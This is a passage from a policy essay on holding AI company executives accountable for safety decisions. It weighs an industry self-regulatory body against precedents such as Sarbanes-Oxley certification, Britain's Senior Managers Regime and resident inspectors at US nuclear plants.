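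According to 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners haven't decided whether SAFA should test models itself.

#### The case for and against self-regulation

The companies can reasonably argue that nobody else is ready. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but 李 reports that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected to new rules. Industry insiders cited in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) say the federal testing centre lacks the expertise and money to examine the strongest models properly. An industry body can rewrite a test within weeks rather than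 the years a legislature may take. Shared standards would also weaken the excuse that a careful company only loses ground to careless ones.

SAFA's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA shows that an industry can discipline its own people, since it fines individual brokers and can bar them from the business. But Austin argues that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it, and no comparable agency oversees SAFA. She also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, and objects that a few executives and officials are deciding the matter in private.

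SAFA has its own conflicts of interest, because the developers will fund it and it will help decide which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models are expected to fall outside the first round, but some people in the industry still fear that the standards will become a barrier to smaller competitors. The list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation director who also advises the federal testing centre, although the planners may not have approached everyone on it. Both know the subject extremely well, but if SAFA accredits auditors, Barnes would be advising a body that decides whether her own organisation and its competitors can work as auditors.

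Self-regulation therefore seems good enough for writing tests and incident forms, where the companies' knowledge matters most and another expert can check the result. It is a poor way to discipline chief executives, because a self-regulatory body would have to punish the people who fund it and could leave it. A state could adopt SAFA's technical standards and leave enforcement to its attorney general.

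### How other industries hold leaders to account

Executives can already be personally liable to shareholders. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors and officers who make no real effort to monitor a danger central to the business. After the 737 MAX crashes, a judge let such a case against Boeing's directors go ahead, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, but the directors' insurers paid. These lawsuits also come after the disaster, and they protect investors rather than the public. Three other systems are meant to hold leaders accountable earlier.

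#### Certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in controls and any fraud involving management. An executive who wilfully certifies a report they know to be false faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The audit committee must consist of independent directors, and it hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor.

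Financial reporting seems to have improved since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), a review by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, found that existing research could not establish how much of the improvement was due to the act. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounts less after the act but did more to change real activities, such as cutting research spending, to reach profit targets. AI executives might similarly cancel an awkward test instead of lying about its result. Convictions for false certification have been rare. In the first big trial, in 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

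The act already binds Dario Amodei, because Anthropic is now a listed company. But his certifications cover what investors need to know, and a danger that falls mainly on other people may not count. For an AI developer, a law could require the chief executive and the head of safety to sign a statement before every major release or internal deployment:

- I have read the safety team's original recommendation, including any dissent.
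- I know of no test result or serious warning that the risk assessment leaves out.
- I have told the independent directors about every decision to go ahead against advice.

The statement should cover facts like these rather than promise that the model is safe. Nobody can honestly certify that a model is safe, and prosecutors couldn't prove that a mistaken forecast was a lie. The independent directors would also hire the outside auditor, which would close the largest gap in the Illinois law.

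Fines would do little to deter a founder. In the worked example, a delay cost a chief executive $90 million on a 2% stake in the company, 18 times the largest fine for false certification. The same fine could ruin a salaried head of safety. The threat of prison or a ban from running an AI developer would deter the richest leaders much more than a fine would.

#### The UK Senior Managers Regime

After the financial crisis, British authorities found it hard to punish bankers because responsibility was widely shared. Since 2016, the most senior people at each bank have needed approval from regulators. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing that every responsibility is assigned to someone. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the person in charge of that area, but only if it proves that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent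 the breach.

The best-known case closely resembles one in which someone raises a safety concern about a leader. Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a colleague he had hired. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, but he kept his job. The case suggests that the regime can punish a chief executive but that a board may still forgive one. In 2023, a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB's chief executive at the time received no fine.

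In a 2020 evaluation by Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. They were answering their own regulator, so the figure is weak evidence. There have been few enforcement cases, either because leaders now behave better or because cases are hard to prove.

At an AI developer, the regime would require a named person to be responsible for each release decision, the company's internal use of models, the handling of safety flags and the monitoring of leaders' accounts, so a safety framework with phrases like "we will determine" would no longer be enough. A regulator could also refuse to approve a head of safety who had no experience or could not say no to the chief executive. The main risk is that the company gives the dangerous responsibilities to someone junior. An overseer can test for this by checking whether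 the person named as responsible for releases could have stopped the last launch.

#### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began placing its own inspectors at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s. Most plants have at least two. They can go almost anywhere without notice, read records and talk to staff. They stay at a plant for at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the company. The commission pays them and recovers most of its costs through fees on the plants.

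Every US nuclear plant has resident inspectors, so researchers can't compare plants with and without them. The inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let it run until February 2002. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. Juries later convicted an engineering manager and an engineer of misleading the commission, but no top executive was convicted.

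Inspectors at an AI developer would be government employees with the right to attend release meetings, open the files behind any decision and speak to staff in private. They would resemble METR's team at Anthropic, except that the company couldn't choose or remove them. It would be sensible to rotate them as nuclear inspectors are rotated, but with shorter stays because AI companies change quickly. Like internal auditors, they should report problems but not help to approve launches.

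### Can regulators do this well?

Many regulators don't understand frontier models well enough, and developers can pay far more for people who do. But an enforcer doesn't need to understand every test to find out whether the chief executive read a dissent or left a warning out of a report. For technical questions, a government can license outside evaluators or hire a small team of inspectors. Six inspectors at each of five developers would cost $30 million a year, at $1 million per inspector. The 0.1% levy discussed earlier would raise more than twice that from Anthropic alone.

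A regulator that shares the developers' interest in speed is a harder problem than one that lacks staff. Austin quotes an FTC official who said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely" (SI is the administration's term for advanced AI). She thinks the government could use its powers to punish companies that slow down. An inquiry led by someone who also manages relations with the companies could still find wrongdoing, but it would be hard to trust if it found nothing.

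Having several enforcers reduces this risk, because the White House doesn't control the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, or the European Commission. But companies may then have to fill in four sets of forms, so states should accept one another's audits where the rules are equally strict. Fixed duties also help. An official has less room to favour a company when the law sets a deadline for reporting an incident than when the official can decide whether the incident was serious. Signs of capture include officials leaving to join the companies they regulate, inspections the company hears about in advance, and years without a published finding.

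### Whether liability makes leaders write less down

If a written objection can become evidence against them, executives may prefer to discuss it by phone. This would damage every other check, because auditors, directors and evaluators all depend on records. The law should therefore not punish a leader who recorded the evidence and made an honest mistake, but it should require one who kept no record to explain why. The British test of reasonable steps works somewhat like this, since good notes are often a manager's best defence. The Illinois ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk similarly exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

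If the law required developers to keep a record before each launch of matters such as the safety team's recommendation and the reason for any override, leaders could no longer legally stay silent about them. They could still hold the real discussion beforehand and write a bland summary afterwards, or invite a lawyer to make the conversation privileged. An auditor can look for this by comparing the files for the last ten releases before liability began with those for the first ten afterwards. If written objections have almost disappeared and lawyers now attend every launch meeting, the auditor should interview the safety staff privately about what they said in those meetings.
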